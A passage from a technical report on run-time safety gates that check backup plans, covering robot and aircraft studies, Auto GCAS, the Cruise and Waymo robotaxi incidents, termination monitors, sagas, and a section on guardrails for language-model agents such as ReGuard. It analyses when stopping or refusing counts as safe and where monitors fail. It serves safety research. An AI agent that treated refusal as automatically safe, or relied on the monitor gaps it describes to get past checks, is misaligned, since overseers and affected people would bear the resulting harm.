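A bad planner therefore reduces availability, the share of the time in which the policy can do its job. Suppose the policy proposes coasting when the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, and the planner can only produce plans that brake at half strength. Coasting would bring the car to 8 metres from the wall, where the planner's plan would need 16 metres to stop it. The gate rejects that plan and brakes fully from its stored one, although coasting was safe. If the planner produced only noise, the car would follow its last good plan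 to a standstill and wait there.

The same mechanism handles a planner that crashes or a check that takes too long. The gate stops waiting at a deadline and follows the stored sequence. The policy regains control when a later sequence passes the check in time. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the two controllers on separate hardware, so that neither can crash the computer that runs the gate.

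### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots that started at rest, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10. Each robot had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. The policy and the planner both used numerical optimisation, which doesn't guarantee a good solution, and the team limited the number of iterations to make both controllers unsafe. The policy steered the robots towards their targets, while the planner tried to send every robot out of the circle.

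In a run with seven robots, the planner produced a sequence in which two paths crossed. The gate rejected it and used the stored sequence to steer the robots apart. In a harder test with 12 robots, the gate rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

Mehmood and colleagues then measured how long a check takes when the gate has to allow for uncertainty. Seven robots have 28 state variables between them, so a grid with 100 values per variable would need 10⁵⁶ points. The checker instead described each set of possible states by a *zonotope*, a many-sided shape that a linear model can move forward with little computation. On a laptop, a check took about 1.5 milliseconds with errors in the measured positions and velocities, and about 2 milliseconds with a fresh disturbance at every step. The robots chose actions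 every 0.3 seconds, so the check used less than 1% of the available time. This speed depends on the robots' linear dynamics, and Mehmood and colleagues say the same kind of calculation is currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

The second study, of groups of F-16 models with 16 nonlinear state variables per aircraft, had to use plain simulation. The aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second on collision courses. The planner used neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has concerned encounters between two aircraft, and nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions even for two aircraft.

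| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The gate required 1,500 feet of separation, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe, but the networks alone forced much wider detours. With 15 aircraft, the model had 240 state variables, and the gate's interventions produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a test with seven aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues changed the required separation to 1,000 and then 500 feet by editing one number. To make the same change in the original system, engineers would have to recompute its tables and retrain the networks.

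The half-foot margin in the largest test may be unreliable because separation was checked only every tenth of a second. If two aircraft pass 1,500 feet apart at a relative speed of 800 feet per second, checking at that interval can overstate their smallest separation by about half a foot. Requiring slightly more separation would remove the doubt. The model also had no wind, and the simulation may have been too slow to use in flight. It ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so a single processor would take around 16 seconds to simulate one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, while the gate had to decide every two seconds. Fifteen processors in parallel could do it in just over a second.

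### What designers still prove beforehand

Part of the proof still had to be done offline in both studies. Someone had to supply the model, as for any of the offline methods, and it had to run fast enough to be useful. Someone also had to supply a first safe plan. The robots started at rest, so their first plan could be to stay there. The aircraft couldn't stop, so their first plan was to fly in clockwise circles forever.

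The hardest part is the argument that a plan's end is safe forever, which the checker applies every time it accepts a plan. In the robot study, each plan ended with zero acceleration, so the robots would coast in straight lines. The checker extended a ray from each robot in its direction of travel and accepted the plan if no two rays crossed. Mehmood and colleagues state that such robots will not collide, and they define a collision as two robots coming within 1.7 units of each other.

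This isn't true of every pair. Suppose one robot moves at speed 1.5, and another, five units ahead and one unit to the side, moves in the same direction at 0.5. Their parallel rays never cross, but after five seconds the faster robot passes the slower one at a distance of 1. The planner sends robots outwards in different directions, so a pair like this is unlikely, and the measured separations stayed above the limit. But the safety theorem assumes that the checker never accepts an unsafe sequence, and this checker could accept one.

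A correct test is just as short. Let p be the position of one robot relative to the other and q its relative velocity. If p · q is at least zero, the robots never get closer. Otherwise, their smallest distance will be

√(|p|² − (p · q)²/|q|²)

and the checker can compare it with 1.7.

The aircraft rule has a different weakness. The checker accepted a plan if, for several seconds at its end, every aircraft was banked at less than 15 degrees and every pair was moving apart. For aircraft that then fly perfectly straight at constant speed, the argument is sound. The squared distance between two of them is

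|p|² + 2(p · q)t + |q|²t²

and once this starts to grow, it grows forever.

However, an aircraft banked at just under 15 degrees isn't flying straight. At 807 feet per second, it turns by about 0.6 degrees per second and completes a circle in just under ten minutes, so two aircraft that are moving apart could meet again. The bank limit does exclude the turns that the networks command, the gentlest of which needs about 33 degrees. This makes straight flight plausible but doesn't establish that the autopilot will level the wings and keep them level. The gap does no harm as long as new plans keep passing, because the gate replaces each plan long before its end. But the guarantee has to hold even if every later plan fails, and then the aircraft would fly whatever comes after the end of the last plan that passed.

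Designers could complete the argument by proving that the autopilot levels the wings within a few seconds, and by requiring the aircraft to separate fast enough that they are still moving apart after the small turn they make in that time. The autopilot proof would cover only one aircraft, with 16 variables, even if the gate guarded 15 aircraft.

So the third premise is false if it means that designers must compute the whole set of admitted states offline. They do need a proof about the states in which plans end. The induction requires only that this proof be established before the gate accepts a plan that relies on it, so in principle it could come after deployment. In practice, designers almost always supply it in advance, because an invariance proof is much harder to automate than a simulation.

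### Four ways to use a plan

Several families of gate rely on backup plans, and they differ mainly in which plans they consider.

*Model predictive shielding* checks one plan per decision. It simulates the policy for one interval and the fallback after that. If the simulated path stays in the allowed set and ends in the terminal set, the gate lets the policy act. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Bastani introduced the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) for systems with known dynamics and no disturbances. A follow-up, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), adds random disturbances and notes that an absolute guarantee is then generally impossible.

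*gatekeeper*, which is unrelated to the workflow of that name in Dalrymple's thesis, also varies the moment of the switch. It simulates the policy for up to some maximum time, followed by the fallback, and looks for the latest switch time that works. Suppose a car approaches a level crossing at 4 metres per second. The tracks lie between 10 and 14 metres ahead, the fallback is full braking, and the terminal set contains the states in which the car is parked clear of the tracks. Braking now would stop the car after 8 metres. Braking in one second would stop it after 12 metres, on the tracks, so model predictive shielding brakes at once. Braking in two seconds would stop it after 16 metres, on the far side. *gatekeeper* finds this plan and lets the car cross.

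In exchange, gatekeeper has to predict several seconds of the policy's actions, so it can't guard a human driver in this way. While the car is approaching the tracks, its backup plan includes another second of the policy's driving. The version Kim and colleagues describe keeps calling the policy during that second, and the policy may then propose actions that differ from the simulated ones. To be sound for every sequence of proposals, the gate would have to record the simulated actions and replay them.

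A gate that uses *backup barrier functions* adjusts the proposed action instead of accepting or rejecting it. The gate simulates the fallback from the current state. Its barrier function is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. The gate then applies the action closest to the proposal that keeps these margins from shrinking too fast. This removes the need to find a formula like d − v²/2, but the gate must calculate how a small change in the current state would alter every later point on the path.

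A backup barrier function can produce thousands of conditions. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, used one to train a four-legged robot that senses obstacles along 120 laser rays. With 20 points on each braking path, the gate had 2,400 margins to check. They merged these, together with conditions on the present and final states and on the size of the commands, into a single smooth function. Its value is never greater than the smallest margin, so the approximation is conservative. A formula then gives the closest safe action, with no optimisation at run time. The robot reached its goal in 73.3% and 76.7% of runs on two real courses. The proof covers their continuous model and the sampled points on each path, but not what happens between those points or how well the model matches the robot.

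*Predictive safety filters* have no fixed fallback. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced a filter that continually updates its safety policy by solving an optimisation problem. In a version without disturbances, the filter chooses the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that

minimise |a₀ − u|², subject to every state on the path being in A and the last being in C

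and applies a₀. If some safe plan begins with the proposal u, then a₀ = u and the policy keeps control. Because the optimiser can choose any actions, it can find plans from states where a fixed fallback would fail. As the horizon grows, these states can cover much more of the viability kernel than any one fallback's recovery region.

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, point out that online optimisation of nonlinear problems can take too long or fail without warning, whereas gatekeeper only simulates candidate paths. When optimisation fails, the system can safely follow its stored plan as long as the model is right. If the real system drifts away from the model, it can reach a state from which no plan, stored or new, satisfies the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*,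 therefore add a second optimisation that always has a solution, because it penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them. It steers the system back towards states where the original problem can be solved.

### How much of the viability kernel they use

Kim and colleagues compared three of these methods, leaving out predictive safety filters. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided that gatekeeper also considers a switch after one interval. This is because gatekeeper then searches a range of switching times that includes the only one model predictive shielding tries. They also prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone wherever a backup barrier function does, except possibly at the edge of that region.

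In a simulation to test how much the fallback matters, a robot moves in a plane past a round obstacle. The policy follows a line on one side of the obstacle, and the fallback steers towards a line on the other side. The plots compare the region where each gate leaves the policy alone with the viability kernel of this four-dimensional model. Backup barrier functions and model predictive shielding rejected many states inside the kernel. An early switch from those states would fail, but the policy could have safely continued for a while and switched later. The region where gatekeeper left the policy alone was visibly larger.

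The difference was greater in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway moved through at twice the robot's top speed. The terminal set included the goal and a side pocket where the robot could hide.

| Method | Policy in control, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Policy in control, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
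| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

With the other two gates, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never got through. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, waited until a later switch was safe, and then went on to the goal. In the highway test, the fallback was a lane change, and the gates that relied on an early switch kept forcing the car out of a lane that was already clear.

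In the hallway, gatekeeper took an average of 10.86 milliseconds per decision when it tried its switching times one after another, and 1.30 milliseconds when it tried them in parallel, about the same as model predictive shielding. These averages come from five simulated trials in each setting, and Panagou, who co-wrote the review, helped develop gatekeeper. The logical relation between the methods doesn't depend on the trials, however. Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper loses its advantage if its search is too short or too coarse, and that no method can make up for a poor fallback or model.

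### Libraries of fallbacks

One remedy for a poor fallback is to give the gate several to choose from. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that simulates a library of fallbacks in parallel, such as stopping, reversing and swerving in different directions. The gate rejects any fallback whose simulated path violates the constraints, then picks the remaining one that leaves the widest choice of actions. It then applies whichever of those actions is closest to the proposal.

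They also give a condition that guarantees the library contains a usable fallback. Suppose some controller could keep the safety margin above γ throughout the horizon, and the library contains a fallback whose path stays within a distance δ of that controller's path. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the fallback's margin stays above γ − Lδ. The fallback is therefore usable whenever δ is smaller than γ/L, so narrow gaps, where γ is small, require a finer library.

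The gate was tested in a simulated hospital with 50 moving people and two or three stretchers that filled the corridor. The stretchers moved at 3 metres per second and the robot at no more than 2.85, so it could not stop in the corridor or outrun them. As the gate detected doors, it generated fallbacks that led into the nearby rooms. It succeeded in 86 of 100 tests, and its calculations took about 8 milliseconds on average. Gatekeeper succeeded in 14, but its only fallback was to retrace the robot's route, so the comparison mostly shows that this was the wrong fallback for a corridor full of faster traffic. The rule for selecting a fallback also mattered, since a version of the library gate that picked whichever fallback changed the policy's action least succeeded only once.

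In another 12 tests, the library gate had a collision or found no permissible action. It isn't sound, because it checks paths only 7.2 seconds ahead and doesn't require them to end in a terminal set. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues deliberately left out that requirement because a terminal set is hard to prove for surroundings that the robot discovers as it moves. If every fallback in the library came with a valid terminal set, and the surroundings and the model stayed fixed, their gate would keep the system safe indefinitely under some technical conditions. Without terminal sets, a larger library makes failure less likely but doesn't start the induction needed to prove that the system stays safe.

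### Auto GCAS

The best-known gate in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a roll and pull-up from its present state, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre, then ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Engineers verified this one manoeuvre in advance. Because the aircraft's computer checks it against the terrain ahead during flight, they did not have to compute the set of recoverable states for all terrain.

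The buffer determines how early the system acts. Pilots can choose a normal setting or a smaller buffer for flying close to the ground, which causes fewer nuisance activations but gives less protection. They can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Engineers had to protect the gate against faulty inputs too, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground.

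The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft. Its developers have also combined it with a system that avoids other aircraft. Technicians were still maintaining the ground collision system on F-16s in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

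This record shows that run-time prediction can work in a fast and dangerous machine with a human as the unverified controller. It falls short of soundness, because a sound method would not leave the remaining 2%. A path that clears the ground ahead also may not end in a control-invariant set, because an aircraft that climbs out of one valley may face a higher ridge beyond it.

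## When stopping or refusing is a safe fallback

A gate that checks backup plans at run time still relies on an offline proof about the states where those plans end. Even if the machine can always stop, the proof must still show that its resting states are allowed. Whether they are depends on what surrounds the machine and on which harms the designer counted as violations.

### Parking, circling and coasting

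The designer of a ground robot must prove that the robot can brake within the available distance and that the brakes will then hold it still. On a slope, the tyres hold only if the coefficient of friction is at least the gradient, which is 0.2 for a 20% hill. The coefficient on ice is about 0.1, so the parked states are not control-invariant on an icy hill that steep.

Even when the brakes hold, stopping prevents only the collisions that the robot would have caused by moving. Roboticists call it *passive safety* when a robot is guaranteed to be standing still if anything hits it. The simulated hospital robot in the previous section could have had that guarantee by stopping in the corridor, but a stretcher would have run into it. To guarantee no collisions at all, the designer must either assume that other traffic avoids a stationary robot or prove that the robot can always reach a place where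 nothing else goes.

A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay up, so its nearest equivalent to parking is a level circle. At speed v and bank angle φ the circle has radius

r = v²/(g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 1.8 kilometres and a lap takes 111 seconds. If the autopilot simply holds the bank, a wind of 10 metres per second carries the circle 1.1 kilometres downwind on every lap, and eventually into a mountain or somebody else's airspace. To stay over the same ground, the aircraft has to vary its bank between about 25 and 35 degrees. The designer must therefore prove that the aircraft can hold the steeper bank without stalling, that the autopilot stays close to the circle in gusts, and that the air along it remains clear.

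Other aircraft make that last claim harder to prove. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the leader. Circling is safe for the wingman only if the leader doesn't fly through the circle, so the proof must also assume something about the leader.

The aircraft also has limited fuel. With an hour's supply, it can fly about 32 laps before it has to land. Circling is therefore a temporary fallback, and the real terminal set is on the runway. A gate that treats circling as permanent could let the policy burn the fuel needed to reach the runway. The state must include the fuel level, and the gate should admit only states with enough fuel to reach a runway.

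A spacecraft near another one can rest by switching its thrusters off, provided that it coasts along a path that keeps its distance. If the other craft is in a circular orbit, there are coasting paths that trace an ellipse around it, twice as long as it is high, once per orbit. The ellipse closes only if the speed is exactly right. With an error of δ in the speed along the orbit, the whole ellipse shifts by

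3δT

per orbit, where T is the time one orbit takes. In a 90-minute orbit, an error of one millimetre per second shifts it by 16 metres.

Suppose the ellipse reaches 200 metres above and below the other craft and 400 metres ahead and behind, and the craft must stay 100 metres apart. After a little over a day, the ellipse will have drifted 300 metres, and the craft can come too close. Corrections use fuel, so they can't continue forever. The designer can instead choose a path that drifts away on purpose. Once the ellipse is well clear of the other craft, a drift of 50 metres per orbit keeps it from drifting back, despite speed errors of up to 3 millimetres per second.

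These proofs all take far less work than computing the viability kernel, and designers can do them once for each type of machine. They show that the machine can keep doing what it is doing. Much else can go wrong, as two incidents with driverless taxis show.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Standards for automated vehicles use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the term refers to a stable stopped condition, and nobody has to show that the risk there is the lowest available.

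On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt. Without that response, the car could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet.

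According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software was designed to respond to a collision by either keeping the car where it was or moving it out of traffic, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software mistook this impact for a side collision and moved the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports an engineering consultancy's finding that the software had lost track of the pedestrian, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and got the car's position wrong.

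A gate that checks only speed and position would count both places as rest. But the car had to drive from one to the other, and that drive was also an action, so it should have needed its own proof of safety. A check against the car's model would probably have passed the drive, because the model didn't include the person under the car. The safety of staying put didn't depend on knowing where she was. Rescuers later asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

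Koopman argues that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone underneath. A short wait for a remote operator would have been enough here, since operators connected within five seconds, though by then the car was already pulling over. His account relies on reports that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume these show the company in the best possible light.

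Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update. It estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is once every 500,000 to 5 million hours, so even the lower rate is 200 times commercial aviation's standard of one per billion hours.

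### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars so quick to leave the road because the company had faced heavy criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Two years later, another company's cars also stopped and blocked traffic.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in congested streets.

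The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, adds that each lasted at least two minutes, that people had to move about 60 cars by hand, and that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* recounts that the mayor texted Waymo about a car that was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

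Every one of these cars was at rest and could have stayed at rest indefinitely, so the parked states were control-invariant. But if the allowed set also requires that a fire engine can get through, some of those states were outside it. A gate that checked only for collisions would have missed this harm and classified the evening as a success.

The harm also depended on how many cars had stopped. One car waiting at a junction usually leaves room to pass, but six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Software that treats each car as independent has a hard time planning for this. Even if every car is safely parked by its own standard, the fleet as a whole may be in a state that the gate forbids.

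Waymo's cars also needed human help to leave their resting state, and the power cut made them all need it at once. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait another 15 minutes. A fallback that works for one car may fail for a fleet if a single event triggers it in every car. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that the company had failed to manage so many requests and should have suspended service sooner. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that require backup remote operations.

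Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since given them more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Cruise's remedy was nearly the opposite, which was to make its cars stay put. Both changes are reasonable responses, but neither "stay where you are" nor "clear the road" is a safe fallback in every state. The designer has to establish when each one is safe, which requires some of the offline work that stopping seemed to remove.

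### Enforcement by termination

Software looks like a better case for stopping, since a program has no momentum. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can achieve if it can only terminate a program. The monitor watches the program's actions one at a time and stops the program before any action that would break the policy. The monitor can't see how the program might have continued.

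Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the beginning of a run breaks the policy, nothing that follows can put it right.
- Every violation has happened by some definite step.

Computer scientists call these policies *safety properties*. "Send no message after reading a secret file" is one, because the forbidden message is sent at a definite step and can't be unsent. "Answer every request eventually" isn't, because at any point an unanswered request could still be answered later.

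The second condition also implies that if a complete run obeys the policy, so does any part of it that starts at the beginning, because a violation in that part would have made the whole run a violation. Stopping a program early therefore never breaks the policy.

In this report's terms, the state is the history of actions so far, and the allowed set contains the histories that obey the policy. Termination is available in every state and leaves the history unchanged. So every allowed state is recoverable, and a gate that checks only the next action is sound, as with the mobile-network cell when its fallback was strong enough. Only the policy itself must be computed in advance. This is the clearest exception to the argument that gating only moves the work, but it depends on a definition under which termination can do no harm.

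Suppose a bank transfer program debits one account and then credits another, under the policy that every debit must be matched by a credit. A run that ends after the debit breaks the policy, but continuing to the credit would satisfy it, so the second condition fails. A monitor that terminates the program between the two actions, perhaps because the credit looks suspicious, causes the violation itself. Terminating a program that steers a car creates the same problem, because the car keeps moving after the program stops.

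Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more if it can also hold actions back and insert new ones. Such a monitor could withhold the debit until the program proposes the matching credit, check both, and then release them together, so a debit with no matching credit would never happen. This works as long as the program can continue without the result of the withheld action.

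### When an AI agent refuses

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment system or the controls of a vehicle. Its usual protection is a *guardrail*, a filter that blocks outputs it classifies as unsafe, so that the agent refuses and does nothing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail only detects danger and doesn't determine what should happen next.

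ReGuard is a guardrail built by training a small language model, with one billion parameters, on the consequences of actions in simulators. The model learns to estimate the smallest safety margin that will follow from an action, much like the value function V in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. ReGuard uses this estimate both to judge the agent's proposed actions and to choose replacements.

In one test, the guardrail received a written description of the road and had to steer a vehicle between obstacles. It could turn left, turn right or go straight, but it could not brake, so stopping was not available as a fallback. Pandya and colleagues first let several recovery policies steer at every step.

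| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

They then used ReGuard as a gate over other models and compared it with a guardrail that could only stop. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but this was because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real vehicle heading for an obstacle would keep moving. It got no more vehicles to the goal than the unprotected agents did. Any evaluation that counts only the violations before a refusal will also miss failures that happen afterward.

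Adding a competent recovery policy to that guardrail hardly helped. Its monitor had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often intervened when a crash was already unavoidable. The gate in the car example that checked only the next state had the same flaw. ReGuard intervened earlier because it had learned to evaluate actions while also learning to recover from them. It still wasn't sound, because it detected only 56% of the proposals from which its own recovery would fail.

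Refusing to act can fail even in a task with no physical motion. In one shopping task, an agent has a cart that costs more than the user's $50 budget, and it can remove at most five items before checkout goes ahead. If the agent refuses to act, the user pays for the full cart. A state with k removals left is recoverable exactly when removing the k most expensive items would bring the cart within budget.

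Suppose the ten items cost $30, $25, $20, $15, $12, $10, $10, $10, $10, and $8. Removing the five most expensive leaves $48. If the agent first removes the $8 item, the lowest total it can then reach is $52, so a step that lowers the bill has made the budget impossible to meet. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. With only eight carts, these results are weak evidence of reliability.

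In the last test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. When it gave advice at moments it classified as dangerous, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. A fallback that works through someone else depends on that person's cooperation, which the gate can't enforce. Pandya and colleagues also note that their method needs a simulator that predicts harm reliably, which many agent tasks lack.

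### Undoing what an agent has done

Much of an agent's work consists of steps that make sense only together. Suppose an agent has to move a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the old ticket, and then the gate refuses to let it buy a new one because the seller looks fraudulent. Allowing the cancellation and refusing the purchase may each be right on its own, but the traveller now has no ticket. If the agent buys the new ticket first, a refusal leaves the old one valid, and a halt after the purchase leaves the traveller with two tickets, which is annoying but fixable. A gate can require this order so that the agent can stop safely between the steps.

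Databases solve a similar problem with *rollback*. The system records a transaction's changes, hides them from other users until all are complete, and restores the earlier values if something goes wrong. Refusing is therefore harmless at any point before the last step, because the system can still undo the changes. But this works only for changes the database controls. An agent that has paid a supplier in the middle of a transaction can't get the money back by restoring a table.

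For such cases engineers use *compensating actions*. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the scheme in *Sagas* (1987). Each step T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ of a long job, except perhaps the last, has a matching action C₁, C₂, … that undoes its effects as far as the application requires. If the job fails after step j, the system carries out

Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In gating terms, this sequence is a backup plan, and its terminal set contains the states in which no job is half finished. Before letting the agent take step j, the gate should check that the sequence would work from the resulting state.

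The designer has to prove more about compensation than about rollback, because other people can see and use the results of each step before it is undone. For example, refunding a payment works only if the recipient still has an account that can be debited. Some compensations also expire. If a booking is refundable for 24 hours, "booked" is a recoverable state for only those 24 hours. A gate that waits over the weekend for a human decision lets the state become unrecoverable, so the state has to include time, as it had to include fuel for the aircraft.

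Other actions have no adequate compensation. An agent can apologise for an email that revealed a medical diagnosis, but the recipient still knows the diagnosis. The designer can put such an irreversible step last, after every other step has succeeded, so that the gate has no later step to refuse. Alternatively, the designer can delay the effect so that the agent can undo the action for a while. For example, a mail server can hold messages for ten minutes, and a deletion command can move files to a bin for 30 days. The gate must then control the server and the bin as well, because an agent that can empty the bin can delete files permanently.

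These measures take far less work than computing a viability kernel, and they may be enough for many office tasks. But somebody still has to classify each tool in advance by which of its effects can be undone, for how long and by whom. A mistake in that classification has the same effect as a wrong recovery region.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

Whether refusal counts as safe also depends on how the specification defines harm. Dalrymple gave an example in the 2024 thesis for ARIA's programme. It considers the people who suffer harm when the AI controller acts but would have escaped it if the controller had done nothing. The specification requires

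P(there is at least one such person) < 10⁻⁴

The checker determines who belongs in this group by running the world model twice with the same values for all the unknowns, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing.

There are good reasons for this kind of comparison. An AI system that balances an electricity grid shouldn't fail its specification because somebody falls off a ladder. Richens, Beard and Thompson show in *Counterfactual harm* that definitions based only on what actually happened can't identify harmful actions in certain scenarios. Dalrymple's formula was only an illustration of what a specification might look like, but under it a controller that does nothing can never cause harm, so refusal is safe by definition.

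The result depends on when "doing nothing" begins. If it begins at the depot, the San Francisco taxis never enter the street and the fire engine gets through, so the delay counts against the AI controller. If it begins once a taxi is standing at the dark junction, doing nothing means staying there. The fire engine is then late in both runs, and nobody counts as harmed by the controller. A gate that repeats this comparison at every action would therefore let every stopped taxi stay put. For a car at speed, doing nothing might mean leaving the wheel and pedals alone, and a controller would pass if it hit the same people that a car with no driver would have hit.

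The Cruise crash shows another gap, because the formula counts only whether a person is harmed, not how badly. The first car had already hurt the woman, so she counts as harmed both in the actual run and in the one where the taxi does nothing from the moment of the first impact. The dragging therefore adds nothing to the probability of harm. To account for it, a specification would have to measure how badly each person is hurt or restart the comparison after the first stop.

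Designers could replace the idle baseline controller with a competent one, such as a driver who keeps junctions clear and stays put after hitting somebody. The comparison would then include harm by omission. But designers would have to specify what the competent controller does in every state and show that it is good enough to be the standard, which is much the same work as designing and proving a fallback.

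## What a recovery guarantee assumes about models, sensors and chance

A proof that a fallback works is a proof about a model, and a state is recoverable only relative to that model. Take again the car that is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1.9 metres per second (x = −2, v = 1.9). With brakes of strength 1, it stops in 1.805 metres. If the brakes deliver only 0.8, it needs 2.26 metres and hits the wall at about 0.64 metres per second. The state stops being recoverable when the braking strength falls below

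1.9²/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.90

so brakes 10% weaker than the model assumes are enough to defeat a correctly proved gate.

A gate that simulates braking until the car stops also needs to simulate a longer period when the brakes are weak. From 10 metres per second, stopping takes 10 seconds at braking strength 1 but 12.5 seconds at 0.8.

### Margins for disturbance, delay and sensing

Designers guard against such errors by proving more than the nominal model requires. A state is *robustly recoverable* if some controller can keep the system in the allowed set forever under every disturbance within the stated bounds. The controller can react to a disturbance only after it happens. Widening the bounds can shrink the set of such states but never enlarge it, because a controller that copes with the wider range also copes with the narrower one.

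The set can shrink to nothing. In the mobile-network cell with half the required fallback strength (x⁺ = 1.08x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.04), loads up to 0.5 are recoverable if there are no disturbances. If a disturbance can add or remove up to w at each step, the limit falls to

(0.04 − w)/0.08

which is 0.25 when w is 0.02. Once w exceeds about 0.037, a single disturbance can push the load past this limit even from zero, and no load is recoverable.

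For the car, suppose that a slope can push it forward by up to w and that the brakes respond τ seconds after the gate calls for them. If the gate doesn't know what the car will do in the meantime, it must assume full throttle. The speed then rises from v to v′ = v + (1 + w)τ before braking starts, and the car needs a total distance of

vτ + (1 + w)τ²/2 + v′²/(2(1 − w))

| What the gate allows for | Distance needed at 4 metres per second |
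|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model is exact | 8 m |
| A slope of up to 0.2 | 10 m |
| The slope and a half-second delay | 15.4 m |
| The slope, the delay, and sensor errors of 0.5 m and 0.1 m/s | 16.5 m |

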